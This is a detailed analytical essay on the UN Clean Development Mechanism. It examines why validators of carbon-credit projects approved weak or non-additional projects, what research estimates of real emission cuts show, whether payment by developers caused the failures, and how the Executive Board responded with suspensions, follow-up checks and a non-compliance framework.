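Errors in real files are seldom as clear-cut as the one in the example. More often, the validator had not shown how it checked a figure. Two issues of the UNFCCC's *Information Note on the Results of the Completeness Checks* (2011), covering October 2010 to April 2011, list the reasons the secretariat sent requests back to validators before the Board considered them. That period began about 20 months after the Board lifted DNV's suspension and nearly eleven months after it lifted SGS's. By then, the secretariat had introduced a two-stage check with a published checklist.

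Some of the faults were clerical. A Vietnamese hydropower project arrived with Swaziland on two of its forms where the other papers had Switzerland, and the validator of an Indian wind project had to be asked for its validation report. Other faults went to the investment test itself:

- For the Song Chung hydropower project, TÜV-Nord submitted a spreadsheet that held only typed numbers and no formulas, so nobody could trace how the developer had reached the return.
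- For a methane project at a Chinese starch factory, the validator LRQA gave a benchmark of 8 per cent on one page of its report and 16 per cent elsewhere. The invented hydro plant, with its return of 10.3 per cent, would fail the test against the first figure and pass it against the second.
- For the three plants of the Muong Kim hydropower project, the investment analysis allowed five years to build each plant, while the design document gave three years. A longer construction period delays the income and so lowers the return.
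- For a methane project at a Chinese alcohol plant, one document had the project displacing 8,718 tonnes of coal a year and another 6,679. The validator, JCI, had queried the amount with the developer, but its report did not explain how it had settled the question.

The secretariat's questions about the Guanaquitas hydroelectric project show how much it expected from a validator. The Colombian validator ICONTEC had compared the plant's building and running costs with data from the energy ministry. The secretariat asked which projects the data covered, their size and location, and the range of their costs. ICONTEC had checked the electricity price against published statistics, but the link to them did not open, and the secretariat asked why the 2007 average was the right price to use. It also asked why the benchmark, a 15 per cent return on the owners' money taken from an investment fund's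 internal figure, was appropriate.

These questions show that a reader of ICONTEC's report could not have told whether the Guanaquitas figures were right, though they don't establish that the figures were wrong. Schneider and Mohr had the same difficulty when they considered grading validators on the quality of their reports. Some reports contained only general statements or repeated the design document, so a reader could not see whether the validator had tested the key assumptions. Schneider and Mohr graded validators on the Board's decisions instead.

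According to UNFCCC, the secretariat gave 247 requests for registration its second, more detailed check from February to April 2011 and sent back 64, about a quarter. Of the 148 problems it recorded, 73 concerned additionality and 46 concerned the choice or use of the baseline method. DNV had 12 of 49 requests sent back and SGS 8 of 27, both close to the overall rate. Two years after DNV's reinstatement, additionality was still the most common weak point, both among validators the Board had suspended and among those it had not.

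### Disagreements over rules that were still changing

A rejection shows that the Board disagreed with the validator, but not that the validator had made a mistake. The best example is the Board's rejection of 14 Chinese wind projects. If all 14 fell within the period of the 2010 rating, they made up more than a fifth of the rejections it counted. The wind farms appeared unprofitable at their feed-in tariffs, the prices the authorities set for the electricity they sold to the grid. The Board noticed that some tariffs were lower than the authorities had announced earlier, or lower than those for similar wind farms outside the CDM. It suspected that the authorities had cut their support for wind power because credits would make up the difference.

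The Board asked the developers to show that the lower tariff had not reduced the incentive to invest, and rejected the 14 projects because the developers could not. A validator that had checked the tariff against the official document would have found it genuine. But the Board was asking about the authorities' motives, and it is hard to see what evidence a validator or a developer could have produced.

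From 2005, the Board's guidance let developers leave out of the investment analysis any subsidy for cleaner technology that a government had introduced after 2001. The Board did not want to penalise governments for supporting renewable energy, since their support would otherwise have made their own projects ineligible for credits. Suppose that $2 million of the invented hydro plant's annual income were such a subsidy. The developer could omit it, the return would drop to about 7.8 per cent, and the plant would pass without any false figures. Schneider and Mohr thought that a potentially large number of such projects got through, and that the dilemma was perhaps impossible to solve. In these cases the validator had applied the rules correctly, but the credits did not represent additional emission cuts.

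The rules also changed while validators were working. The Board issued new guidance at nearly every meeting, sometimes only after a problem had turned up in a project that a validator had already submitted. Validators told Schneider and Mohr that the Board and the secretariat raised an issue with one project and ignored it in another. Some of the drop in automatic registration may therefore reflect a stricter Board rather than worse validation. Schneider and Mohr looked for ways to remove the effect of new guidance from the ratings, but these were either hard to apply or made little difference to the results.

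The ratings could also be too high. A project earned the full score if the Board registered it automatically, even if it was not additional and nobody had noticed. Validators earned nothing for turning weak projects away, because the ratings counted only approved projects. Negative opinions were not public, and doubtful projects often ended without one, because the developer withdrew or the file stayed open. The ratings also left out verification. They are a reasonable measure of how well validators met the Board's expectations, as Schneider and Mohr intended, but they cannot show how many of the credits were real.

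### How many of the credits were real

Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate how often validations were wrong across the whole scheme in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study led by the Öko-Institut and paid for by the European Commission. They judged how likely each main type of project was to be additional and to have its emission cuts counted correctly. That likelihood was low for 85 per cent of the projects covered and 73 per cent of the credits they could supply up to 2020. It was high for only 7 per cent of the credits, a figure also cited in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why did the clean development mechanism produce low quality carbon offsets*. Wind and hydropower were the main problem, according to *Clean Development Mechanism*, a summary by INFRAS, one of the institutes involved.

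These are judgements about categories, so they cannot establish that any particular wind farm would have gone ahead without credits. The study also drew criticism, as the title of Carbon Mechanisms' *CDM critique helpful overzealous and under fire itself* indicates.

Calel and colleagues used a more direct test. They located 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM, and estimated the wind at each site and its distance to the nearest grid connection. They then looked for pairs of farms built in the same state and year in which the farm with credits was larger, had more wind and was closer to the grid than the farm without them. If a developer had built the worse farm without credits, the better one should not have needed them either.

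One such pair is in Gujarat. In 2011 a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi with CDM support. Another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without it that same year at Surajbari, ten miles away. The smaller farm's site would yield about 5 per cent less power per unit of capacity and was three miles further from a substation.

Calel and colleagues found at least one worse farm built without support for 257 of the 476 registered projects. Those 257 accounted for 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power, or about 27 million. The researchers regard this as a minimum, because they counted a project as genuine if it had no suitable neighbour for comparison. They also compared the scheme with a lottery that gave the same support to wind farms at random. The lottery gave fewer credits to these plainly profitable farms than the scheme did in more than 99 of every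 100 draws.

The test assumes that a larger, windier and better-connected farm is more profitable than its neighbour. A large farm might have had costs that the data do not show, for example from trouble acquiring land. When Calel and colleagues required the unsupported farm to be worse by a factor of 1.2 on all three measures, the 27 million credits fell to 16 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the total. With a factor of two, a little over 5 million remained. When they compared only farms with turbines from the same manufacturer, about 6.5 million remained, partly because there were fewer farms to compare. The evidence is strong that many of these projects did not need the credits, but weaker that the share was one half.

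Estimates for other kinds of project vary. In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024) matched CDM proposals from Chinese manufacturers with official data on the firms' emissions. Many of the proposals were for equipment that saves energy or reuses waste heat. The firms had predicted that their projects would cut emissions by about 20 per cent on average. In the four years after a project began, emissions at firms with registered projects rose by 49 per cent compared with similar firms that never applied. Most of the rise came from firms that were growing quickly anyway. Using a model of the firms' decisions, Chen and colleagues estimated that 64 per cent of the registered firms had needed the credits, and that about a third of the credits went to the rest.

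They also estimated the opposite error, which the ratings could not measure. In their model, 39 per cent of the applicants that needed the credits failed to get their projects registered. Whoever judged the applications had only a rough idea of each firm's true costs, and so turned away good projects along with bad ones. Stricter screening would not have helped much, because in the model it discouraged good and bad projects in similar proportions.

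The broadest review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. It included only studies that compared projects with a credible control group or an equivalent benchmark. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16 per cent of the credits issued to these projects represented real emission cuts. They found no statistically significant cuts from wind power. For projects that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as waste, they estimated that 68 per cent of credits represented real cuts.

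The 16 per cent figure covers more than the CDM. The review includes forestry and cookstove projects, most of whose credits came from other schemes, and it has no qualifying studies of hydropower, the largest source of CDM credits. It is also not entirely independent of the earlier critics, since Lambert Schneider co-wrote both the review and the 2010 rating. Calel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who worked separately from Schneider and his co-authors, also found substantial numbers of projects that had not needed the credits.

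### How much of this was the validators' doing

All these estimates measure the combined result of the rules, the host governments, the validators and the Board, and validators could not have prevented some of the false credits. For example, a factory had little reason to destroy the waste gas HFC-23 without credits, so the project was additional, and the factory could measure accurately what it destroyed. But Calel and colleagues cite evidence that some factories ran overtime to make more of the gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth far more than the refrigerant. A validator could have checked every figure and still approved the project.

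Validators had a better chance of spotting the problem with the wind farms. A validator at Jangi could have asked why the owners of a much smaller farm on a worse site nearby had built it without credits. Calel and colleagues needed only each farm's size, location and completion date, plus weather and grid data, and a validator with an engineer on its team could have obtained most of that for the region where it was working. Their full method relied on hindsight, though, because some of the comparison farms were completed after the validator had signed its report. To test whether this mattered, they compared each project only with farms completed in the preceding 12 months, and the result hardly changed.

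The researchers place much of the blame on India's national authority, which had to approve each project first. It looked for contributions to sustainable development, which favoured large farms in windy places, and according to the diplomatic cables it took the developer's word on additionality. The researchers also traced 124 Indian wind farms that were built even though their developers had applied for credits without success. By their test, only 43 per cent of these would have counted as plainly profitable, compared with 54 per cent of the registered farms. If anything, the process had favoured the stronger investments.

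It is hard to tell how much of that filtering validators did. Worldwide, host governments approved about 65 per cent of applications. Calel and colleagues report that validators requested registration for practically all of those, and that the Board approved more than 95 per cent of the requests. Validators therefore stopped almost nothing after host-government approval. They may have stopped more before it, because a developer could drop a project after difficult questions from its validator, and the project would then count as one that never received approval. Chen and colleagues found that only 56 per cent of the Chinese manufacturing proposals ended in registration. The Board's rejections of validated projects seem too few to explain that, so most of the unregistered proposals probably dropped out earlier. Neither study could show how many of them a validator had turned down.

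## Did payment by project developers cause the failures?

Payment by developers gave validators a reason to approve weak projects. In March 2010 the Board found that a large validator, TÜV SÜD, had approved some projects despite its own doubts about them. The published findings on DNV and SGS do not include pressure from clients, and most of the failures they list have other plausible causes, such as a shortage of experts. Payment probably made validators more lenient, but the size of the effect can't be measured from the records because developers paid every validator.

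### The argument from delegation theory

Emma Lund, a political scientist at Lund University, argued in *Dysfunctional delegation* (2010) that the supervision of CDM projects was badly designed from the start. She used delegation theory, which studies what happens when one body (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent). In the CDM, the Board was the principal and the validators were its agents.

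The Board had good reasons to delegate. Most validators were large certification firms with experience of similar work, and they could specialise in particular regions or types of project. But a principal has to give up some control to benefit from an agent's expertise, and the agent may use that freedom to pursue its own aims. Delegation theorists call the resulting loss "slack".

A principal normally hires its agent and can replace it if the work is poor, but the Board did not hire the validators. In her doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Governance in Practice* (Lund, 2013), Lund summarised the argument, which has five steps:

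1. Developers select and pay the validators that check their projects.
2. Validators therefore attract clients by letting projects through easily, although the Board wants strict checks.
3. Buyers and sellers of credits lose nothing if a project is not additional, so no injured party complains to the Board.
4. Environmental groups could complain instead, but they know much less about a project than its developer and validator do.
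5. The Board cannot watch validators closely enough to catch and punish all the slack.

The lawyer Joëlle de Sépibus made a similar argument at the time in *The environmental integrity of the CDM* (de Sépibus, 2009), comparing validators to credit rating agencies. Investment banks had chosen and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to their mortgage-backed securities, many of which turned out in 2007 to be of poor quality. The comparison illustrates the danger, but it is not evidence about what validators did.

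### How well the steps hold

Nobody disputes the first step, since the UNFCCC rules provided for it. The second is less certain. A favourable report did little to help a developer get credits if the Board then challenged it, and the Board demanded corrections to most projects, which delayed them. A developer with a sound project therefore had some reason to hire a careful validator. A developer with a weak project had more to gain from one that would overlook its problems, provided that the Board did not raise them either.

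So the temptation to be lenient depended on the Board as well as on the fee. In an invented example, a validator makes $10,000 on each validation, and a client will bring it 20 more projects if it approves a weak one. Refusing costs the validator $200,000. If the Board catches one weak approval in ten, and each one it catches costs the validator $500,000 in extra work and lost business, approving costs $50,000 on average, so the validator does better to approve. If the Board caught one in two, approving would cost $250,000 and the validator would do better to refuse, even though the client would still be paying it.

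The best evidence for the second step would be a record of developers leaving validators that had turned their projects down, but such a record would be hard to assemble because negative opinions were not public. DNV's claim that it lost no clients through its suspension is only weak evidence that developers cared little about a validator's standing with the Board, because the suspension was short and left existing contracts in place.

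The third step is stronger. An investor who relies on false company accounts may lose money and can sue, but a government that buys a credit representing no real emission reduction has no loss to complain about. De Sépibus cites a study that found that host countries, buyer countries, developers, validators and even the World Bank all had an interest in presenting the scheme favourably.

The fourth step holds for most projects. Anyone could comment on a project during the 30-day period, but according to Lund few groups did. International Rivers objected to particular dams, but a waste-heat boiler inside a cement works was much less likely to attract a campaign because, unlike a dam, it had few neighbours or opponents.

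The fifth step also has support. Green, who applied the same theory to the CDM, found little evidence that its "police patrol" oversight, or routine inspection by the principal, was working well. The Board had accredited SGS in every scope shortly before it found the company's faults. It also rejected few of the projects that validators approved, although later research suggests that many of these projects did not need the credits.

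The steps show that validators had a motive for leniency and a fair chance of getting away with it. Only evidence from inside a validator could show that they acted on that motive, and the Board came closest to finding some at TÜV SÜD.

### TÜV SÜD approved projects that it doubted

TÜV SÜD did much more of the scheme's work than most validators. According to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, the German company had validated 1,147 projects by the end of February 2010, nearly a fifth of the total. It had also verified almost 84 million of the 395 million tonnes of emission cuts that validators had confirmed by then. The Board suspended it on 26 March 2010.

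The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* gives two grounds for the suspension. The first arose when assessors, checking project files to confirm that TÜV SÜD had made earlier corrections, noticed that the company had withdrawn a number of projects. They investigated and concluded that it had given some of these projects a positive validation opinion despite its concerns about their additionality. TÜV SÜD's corrective actions did not satisfy the Board, which agreed with the Accreditation Panel that the episode cast doubt on the company's ability to deliver "a sound opinion that was not influenced by undue pressure".

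This is the most direct evidence for Lund's argument, because a lack of expertise cannot explain why TÜV SÜD approved the projects despite its doubts about their investment analyses.

But the Board did not say where the pressure came from. The client is the obvious candidate, since it stood to gain from a positive opinion, but the pressure could also have come from managers who wanted to finish more validations. The Board did not say how many projects were involved, name them, or describe the doubts. One employee might have raised a concern that a colleague then answered in good faith. TÜV SÜD might also have thought that a project would have gone ahead without credits but still met the Board's test, as some subsidised projects did.

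If TÜV SÜD offered explanations of this kind, they did not persuade the Board. It told the company to fully analyze the root causes and ensure that its future work was independent and of good quality. The Board recorded a doubt about TÜV SÜD's ability to resist pressure, but did not find that any particular client had applied it.

It is unclear how much harm the approvals did. TÜV SÜD withdrew the projects, and if it did so before the Board registered them, they earned no credits. The Board did not say when or why the company withdrew them. The company may have found the problems late through its own controls, or it may have expected the Board to object.

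The second, more familiar ground was staff competence. TÜV SÜD accepted three months' working experience in a technical area as enough to qualify someone for CDM work in that area. The Board decided that this was too little to give it confidence in the staff.

TÜV SÜD's case also went to an appeal panel before the Board made its decision. The panel concluded that the questions raised in the appeal "were not substantiated". It also did its own review and made recommendations, and the Board noted that this went beyond the panel's mandate. The Board's decision does not set out the disputed points or the recommendations. The panel's conclusion therefore allowed the suspension to go ahead, but it does not independently confirm that TÜV SÜD had given in to pressure.

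Eco-Business attributed the suspension to "procedural breaches". That description fits the breach of the three-month rule but understates the first ground, which was that the company approved a project against its own judgement.

### KEMCO, suspended the same day

On the day it suspended TÜV SÜD, the Board also partially suspended the Korea Energy Management Corporation (KEMCO), a much smaller validator with 0.8 per cent of all validations, or roughly 50 projects, and a single verified project. The Board rejected KEMCO's application for re-accreditation, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the Suspension*. KEMCO's existing accreditation ran until March 2012. The Board suspended it in 12 of the 15 sectoral scopes and let it operate normally in the other three, which included energy industries.

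The Board again gave two grounds. KEMCO had still not fully built the validation manual's requirements into its own system, "despite the many opportunities that were provided", and it had allowed staff to qualify through energy auditing experience alone. Energy auditors look for ways a building or factory can use less energy, which might help them judge a project that replaces old boilers but prepares them poorly to judge a forestry project.

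The two decisions have almost the same layout and wording. Both mention a failed appeal, and both gave the company six months to make corrections or lose its accreditation. But the Board asked KEMCO only to meet the accreditation standard and wrote nothing about pressure or independence. The phrase "undue pressure" therefore looks like a deliberate comment on TÜV SÜD rather than standard wording.

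KEMCO's clients also selected and paid it, so this arrangement did not always leave signs of pressure that assessors could find. KEMCO also had far fewer files where such signs could appear.

### What payment can explain at DNV and SGS

The findings on DNV and SGS do not mention client pressure, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The assessors could discover TÜV SÜD's doubts only because those doubts had left some trace. DNV kept such poor records of its experts' work that an objection might have left no trace.

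Payment by developers could also have weakened validation without any pressure to approve a particular project. Lund cites several studies which found that competition for clients had pushed prices down. Validators spent less time on each project and used more unqualified staff, and many had too much work to examine developers' documents critically. A developer that only wants its project approved has little reason to pay for a thorough check. On this account, DNV's missing technical review and SGS's weak qualification rules were ways of saving money.

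Choosing validators on price may have contributed to the failures, but a public body that always took the lowest bid could produce the same result. Payment by developers better explains approvals that were too generous than the faults that assessors recorded at DNV and SGS. A validator could please its clients without leaving internal audits unfinished or technical areas undefined, although it may have felt little urgency about fixing these faults.

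### Other explanations

Several other causes could have produced poor validations without any bias towards clients. Where errors should appear and when they should become less common depends on the cause.

| Explanation | Where errors should appear | When they should become less common |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | In clients' favour, even among competent staff, and mainly where the Board is unlikely to notice | When someone else selects and pays validators, or the Board catches more errors |
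| Scarce expertise | In unfamiliar industries and among inexperienced staff | As staff gain experience and more companies win accreditation |
| Fast-growing demand | In busy periods and at the companies with the most work per employee | When applications slow down |
| Ambiguous additionality rules | In judgements about additionality, and rarely in metered quantities | When the Board sets clearer tests |
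| Changing guidance | In files that validators prepared shortly before a new Board decision | When the guidance settles |

Scarce expertise is the explanation with the broadest support in the Board's findings, because poor rules for deciding who was competent were the only fault common to all four suspensions.

Green also stressed that qualified firms were scarce, and worried that this could lead to monopoly and collusion. Scarcity complicates Lund's argument. If validators were scarce, a developer that disliked one validator's questions had few others to turn to, and an overworked validator could lose a client without much harm. But Lund's sources describe strong price competition, so scarcity cannot have protected validators completely. The balance between scarcity and competition may have varied by industry, because some scopes had only a few accredited validators and others had many.

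Fast-growing demand fits the press reports of overwork at DNV and SGS, but it is a poor explanation for their weak rules on staff qualifications.

The ambiguity of the additionality rules matters because most rejections turned on additionality. The related rules on baselines also left room for judgement. De Sépibus describes three permitted approaches to setting a baseline, from which the developer had to select the one it considered most appropriate:

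- existing or past emissions;
- the emissions of an economically attractive technology, taking account of barriers to investment;
- the average emissions of similar projects from the previous five years that performed in the top 20 per cent of their category.

A hypothetical factory emits 20,000 tonnes a year after installing new equipment. It would earn 80,000 credits a year if measured against its past emissions of 100,000 tonnes, 50,000 against the 70,000 tonnes that an attractive modern technology would have emitted, or 35,000 against the 55,000-tonne average for the best recent projects. The developer had to use an approved calculation method, which narrowed its choice, but two competent and honest validators could still have disagreed about which approach suited the factory. On additionality, Lund notes that only a project's owners can really know whether they would have built it without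 the credits.

Changing guidance probably made this worse. The original definitions were abstract, and the Board filled in the details through many separate decisions. By 2009 it had approved more than 100 methods for calculating baselines. Additionality was still a common weak point in 2011, which suggests the problem continued after any early adjustment period.

These explanations can also reinforce one another. Vague rules are hard for an honest validator to apply, and they let a lenient one approve a weak project without breaking any rule. Lund wanted to replace the additionality rules as well as the payment arrangement, because she thought even well-intentioned validators would struggle to apply the existing rules strictly.

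### No validator had a different paymaster

The most obvious test, whether validators' errors favoured their clients, cannot distinguish the effect of payment from incompetence. The errors start in the developer's documents and mostly lean towards more credits, so a validator that checks these documents badly will let such errors through even if it does not care whether its client succeeds.

Chen and colleagues estimate that some deserving Chinese applicants also failed to get registered, which fits poor information better than simple favouritism. But those applicants had to get past their government and the Board too, so the estimate doesn't isolate what validators did.

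A proper test would compare validators whose clients selected and paid them with similar validators that someone else selected and paid. The CDM had no validators of the second kind. Suppose that validators wrongly approved 30 of every 100 projects. The Board's files would look much the same whether client pressure caused 25 of these errors and ignorance five, or the reverse. A trial among pollution auditors in Gujarat made this comparison, but it concerned factory pollution, not carbon credits.

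The five validators that Schneider and Mohr graded all had the same kind of payment arrangement with their clients, so something else must explain the gaps between their grades. But a bias common to all five would lower every grade and not show up in the ranking.

The closest thing to a comparison group is the UN secretariat and its outside experts, who were not paid by the developer under review. They examined the same projects as the validators and helped the Board find fault with most of them. Developers' payments to the validators may explain part of the difference in findings, but the reviewers also had the latest guidance and a finished report to criticise, and they could demand more evidence without having to collect it themselves.

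### Later research on carbon offset auditors

The voluntary carbon market still uses the same payment arrangement. Companies in this market buy credits to support claims about their climate impact, although no treaty requires them to. Developers choose an auditor from a list approved by a registry, the organisation that issues the credits. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), SGS, DNV and Bureau Veritas are among the largest auditors in this market.

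Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a July 2025 editorial in *Science* that auditors cannot guarantee the quality of carbon offsets. In a longer report, they examined 95 forest, rice-growing and cookstove projects that had received too many credits, according to peer-reviewed research or to Verra, the largest registry. According to their account of the results, reproduced by REDD-Monitor in *Caveat emptor*, 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had taken part in at least one of the 305 audits of these projects.

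Giles and Coglianese concluded that the problem went beyond a few bad auditors, and their figures support this. But the figures don't show that payment was the cause. With more than nine audits for every approved auditor, a large share of auditors would probably have worked on at least one of these projects even if the work had been assigned at random. The study did not compare the auditors' record on these projects with their record on sound ones. A weak calculation method that every auditor had to follow could also have produced this result.

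Verra made some of these objections in *Beyond the Headlines*. It pointed out that the 95 projects came from 2,485 on its register, and that four auditors had done most of the validations in which it had identified problems. Both counts can be right, since many auditors may have had one problem project while a few had a dozen. Verra also blamed other causes, including alleged fraud by the former head of a cookstove company and outdated methods for forest projects. It presented its suspension of four auditors over 37 rice projects as proof that its oversight worked. Giles and Coglianese replied that their sample was never meant to be representative. They also argued that the reason for each excess of credits did not matter, because auditors had approved the credits anyway.

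That reply works against the claim that auditors guarantee quality, which was their main target. It works less well as an argument about payment, which depends on why the auditors failed. An auditor deceived by a fraudulent developer might have been deceived whoever paid it. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) has the same weakness. It blames developer payment for auditors' acceptance of inflated assumptions about methane from American livestock manure, but the example shows only that they accepted the assumptions.

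Giles and Coglianese cite better evidence from research on auditing in general. In an interview for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, they distinguished an auditor's financial interest from self-serving bias, an unconscious tendency to reach conclusions that suit oneself or one's client. They described experiments in which auditors who imagined representing the seller in an invented transaction leaned towards the seller's view, although no money was at stake. In another experiment, requiring financial auditors to explain their reasoning to a small panel made the bias worse.

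If validators had the same bias, spot checks would have had little chance of finding it. The assessors who examined TÜV SÜD found a conflict between what the company thought and what it certified. A validator with an unconscious bias would believe its own favourable opinion, so its files would contain no doubts. The bias would also affect a judgement about additionality more easily than a meter reading. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) highlights this point in the study.

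Giles also argued that stricter supervision could not solve the problem, because an auditor that rejected most of its clients' credits would get no more work. Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* quotes a similar passage from the editorial about how auditors could "maintain their livelihoods". The argument is convincing for a single auditor that becomes strict while its competitors do not. But if a regulator made all auditors strict at once, developers would have no lenient one to switch to. The CDM Board was better placed to do this than Verra is, because only the Board could issue CDM credits, whereas a developer unhappy with Verra can take its next project to another registry.

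Verra responded that the party seeking certification usually pays in other industries too, and that oversight and accountability matter more than who pays. The auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, also rejected the study. It argued that auditors only check whether a project follows the rules, and that the registry is responsible for the credits. But according to Giles and Coglianese, the association acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work and described the practical difficulties of addressing it as "unresolved".

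## What did the regulator do after it found the failures?

The Board's supervision was supposed to outweigh validators' incentive to be lenient with the developers who paid them. After the suspensions, the Board had assessors check the validators' corrections, wrote clearer rules, and devised a score for each validator that could lead to sanctions. But it published little of what its assessors found. It also set the score that would trigger a spot check so high that a validator could misjudge additionality in more than half of its projects without triggering one. By mid-2010 the Board had never made a validator replace a credit, and there is no sign that it reopened projects already registered based on validations by DNV or SGS.

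### Checking the corrections

The Board suspended four validators between November 2008 and March 2010. It lifted each suspension on the Accreditation Panel's advice and then ordered further checks to see whether the corrections worked in practice. The CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-fifth Meeting Report* (2010) gives the dates for TÜV SÜD and KEMCO.

| Validator | Start of suspension | End of suspension | Length | Further checks |
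|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 77 days | Closed 12 February 2010 |
| SGS | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | 84 days | Closed 28 May 2010 |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 126 days | Assessment due within three months |
| KEMCO (12 of 15 scopes) | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 126 days | Three more assessments of its work on projects |

The suspensions were short because each company could get its rights back as soon as it repaired its faults, with a limit of six months. The approach was a sensible way to get procedures fixed but a weak deterrent. A validator could neglect its controls for years and, if the Board noticed, lose three or four months of new submissions while keeping its existing contracts. TÜV SÜD, for example, was accepting three months' experience as a qualification after the Board had suspended two of its rivals, partly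 for poor rules on competence.

DNV's case stayed open much longer than its suspension lasted. The Board had ordered a visit within three months of reinstating the company, by mid-May 2009. In late September, the CDM Accreditation Panel was still discussing the progress of the follow-up and planned to update the Board in confidence. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-second Meeting Report* (2010), the Board closed the case on 12 February 2010, a day short of a year after it lifted the suspension.

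The long follow-up could reflect well or badly on the Board. Assessors may have kept finding unfinished work and refused to sign it off, or the delay may have been administrative, since the panel was worried about how long the secretariat took to recruit and deploy staff. DNV worked normally during the follow-up, and the Board had renewed its accreditation in all 15 scopes.

The follow-up on SGS took less than six months. The CDM Executive Board asked assessors to focus on technical review and staff competence, and closed the case in May 2010, according to its *Fifty-fourth Meeting Report* (2010).

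KEMCO's record was more erratic. By December 2009 it had passed a performance assessment, in which assessors examine a validator's work on a real project. The Board partially suspended it in March 2010, and by May it had failed another assessment. The Board lifted the suspension anyway in July and relied on the three extra assessments to check whether the corrections had worked.

The Board also gave validators more guidance. The Kyoto countries had asked for a validation manual in December 2006, and the Board adopted one in November 2008, at the meeting where it suspended DNV. In 2009 it gathered its accreditation requirements into a single standard. It was slower to address the first fault it had found at DNV, the failure to work out what each technical area required. The Board did not agree on an approach to defining those areas until 30 July 2010, twenty months after the suspension, and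 it still needed a draft of the revised standard. A validator could have drawn up its own list, as SGS promised to do in 2009, but DNV's complaint that the requirement was unclear had more merit than the Board acknowledged at the time.

Automatic registration rates give some evidence of whether validations improved. According to UNFCCC figures, the Board automatically registered 66 of the 111 DNV projects (59 per cent) on which it reached a final decision in the first half of 2010. In the two years to March 2010, none of the five validators that Schneider and Mohr graded had reached 40 per cent. But BVC's rate also rose, from 30 per cent to 66 per cent (19 of 29 projects), even though the Board had neither suspended nor spot-checked it.

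Suspension therefore can't explain the improvement by itself. A more likely cause is the secretariat's completeness check, which the Board widened for requests submitted after 1 September 2009. The secretariat refused 31 of DNV's requests and 17 of BVC's at that stage, which kept many poor files from reaching the Board in their original form.

### Findings that the Board kept to itself

By July 2010 the Board had carried out 11 spot checks, according to Schneider and Mohr's count from its meeting reports. It kept the companies' names secret until November 2008. After that it published them, but it explained what assessors had found only when it suspended a company.

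The CDM Executive Board ordered a spot check of TÜV NORD in December 2009 and closed it on 26 March 2010, the day it suspended TÜV SÜD. At the same meeting, it renewed TÜV NORD's accreditation in all 15 scopes, according to the Board's *Fifty-third Meeting Report* (2010). TÜV NORD may have had excellent procedures, or faults that the Board considered tolerable. Because the findings on TÜV NORD and JCI are missing, nobody outside the Board can check whether it treated similar companies alike.

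The Board also gave an incomplete account to the countries that supervised it. In its 2009 annual report, published by the UNFCCC, the Board described two spot checks in the preceding year and said they had led to two suspensions. It left out the JCI visit, which took place in the same period and did not lead to a suspension.

Some secrecy was reasonable, because a spot-check report might name employees or disclose a client's finances, and a company should be able to dispute a finding before its customers read it. But Schneider and Mohr pointed out that the Board's panels on calculation methods also dealt with individual cases and published their meeting reports and recommendations. They proposed splitting the accreditation teams' reports into a public part and a confidential part. In September 2009, the Accreditation Panel had discussed wider publication and asked the secretariat to analyse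 what it would involve.

Publishing the findings could also have changed developers' incentives. Developers with sound projects would have had a reason to avoid validators with bad reports, since those validators could soon lose the right to submit projects, but developers with weak projects might have sought them out.

Until 2010 the Board ordered spot checks case by case, usually because something in a particular project had caught its attention. As a result, it spot-checked SGS but never BVC, the validator with the worst rating in both of the Öko-Institut's studies. The Board renewed BVC's accreditation in all 15 scopes in March 2010, which involved an assessment at the company's offices. But SGS had passed the same kind of assessment only months before its spot check.

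### A score for every validator

In July 2007, long before it suspended anyone, the Board decided to replace this improvised approach with a framework for dealing with validators' failures systematically. In December 2008 the Kyoto countries told it to finish the framework within a year, to set transparent criteria for sanctions, and to publish regular statistics on each validator's performance.

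On 11 September 2009, the day it suspended SGS, the CDM Executive Board adopted an outline of how it would respond to validators' failures. *Policy Framework to Address Non-Compliance by Designated Operational Entities* starts from the principle that the Board will address any failure by a validator to meet a requirement. It sorts failures into three grades, from A, for isolated problems with little effect, to C, for those that threaten the credibility of the whole scheme. The possible consequences were a warning, an extra performance assessment, a charge for the cost of reviews, a spot check, and a full or partial suspension.

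Little of this list was in use by the following summer. In December 2009 the Board approved a plan to implement the framework and asked the secretariat to add sanctions other than spot checks and suspensions. It also emphasised that it would keep its role in deciding when to order a spot check. In February 2010 it provisionally adopted weights for different kinds of error, and in March it set two thresholds.

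A validator that reached the first threshold would receive a notice telling it to find the root cause of its errors and correct them. If it reached the second, the Board would receive a proposal for a spot check, which it could reject. Schneider and Mohr noted in July that the framework still specified no other sanction.

The Board took 32 months to get from the decision to the thresholds, and it had suspended all four companies without a working framework. One reason for the delay was its workload. According to UNFCCC, the Board considered an average of 73 registration cases and 20 requests for credits at each meeting in the year to October 2009. Its sessions often ran well past the planned eight hours a day. Reviewing poor validations left the Board little time for policy, including how to remedy them.

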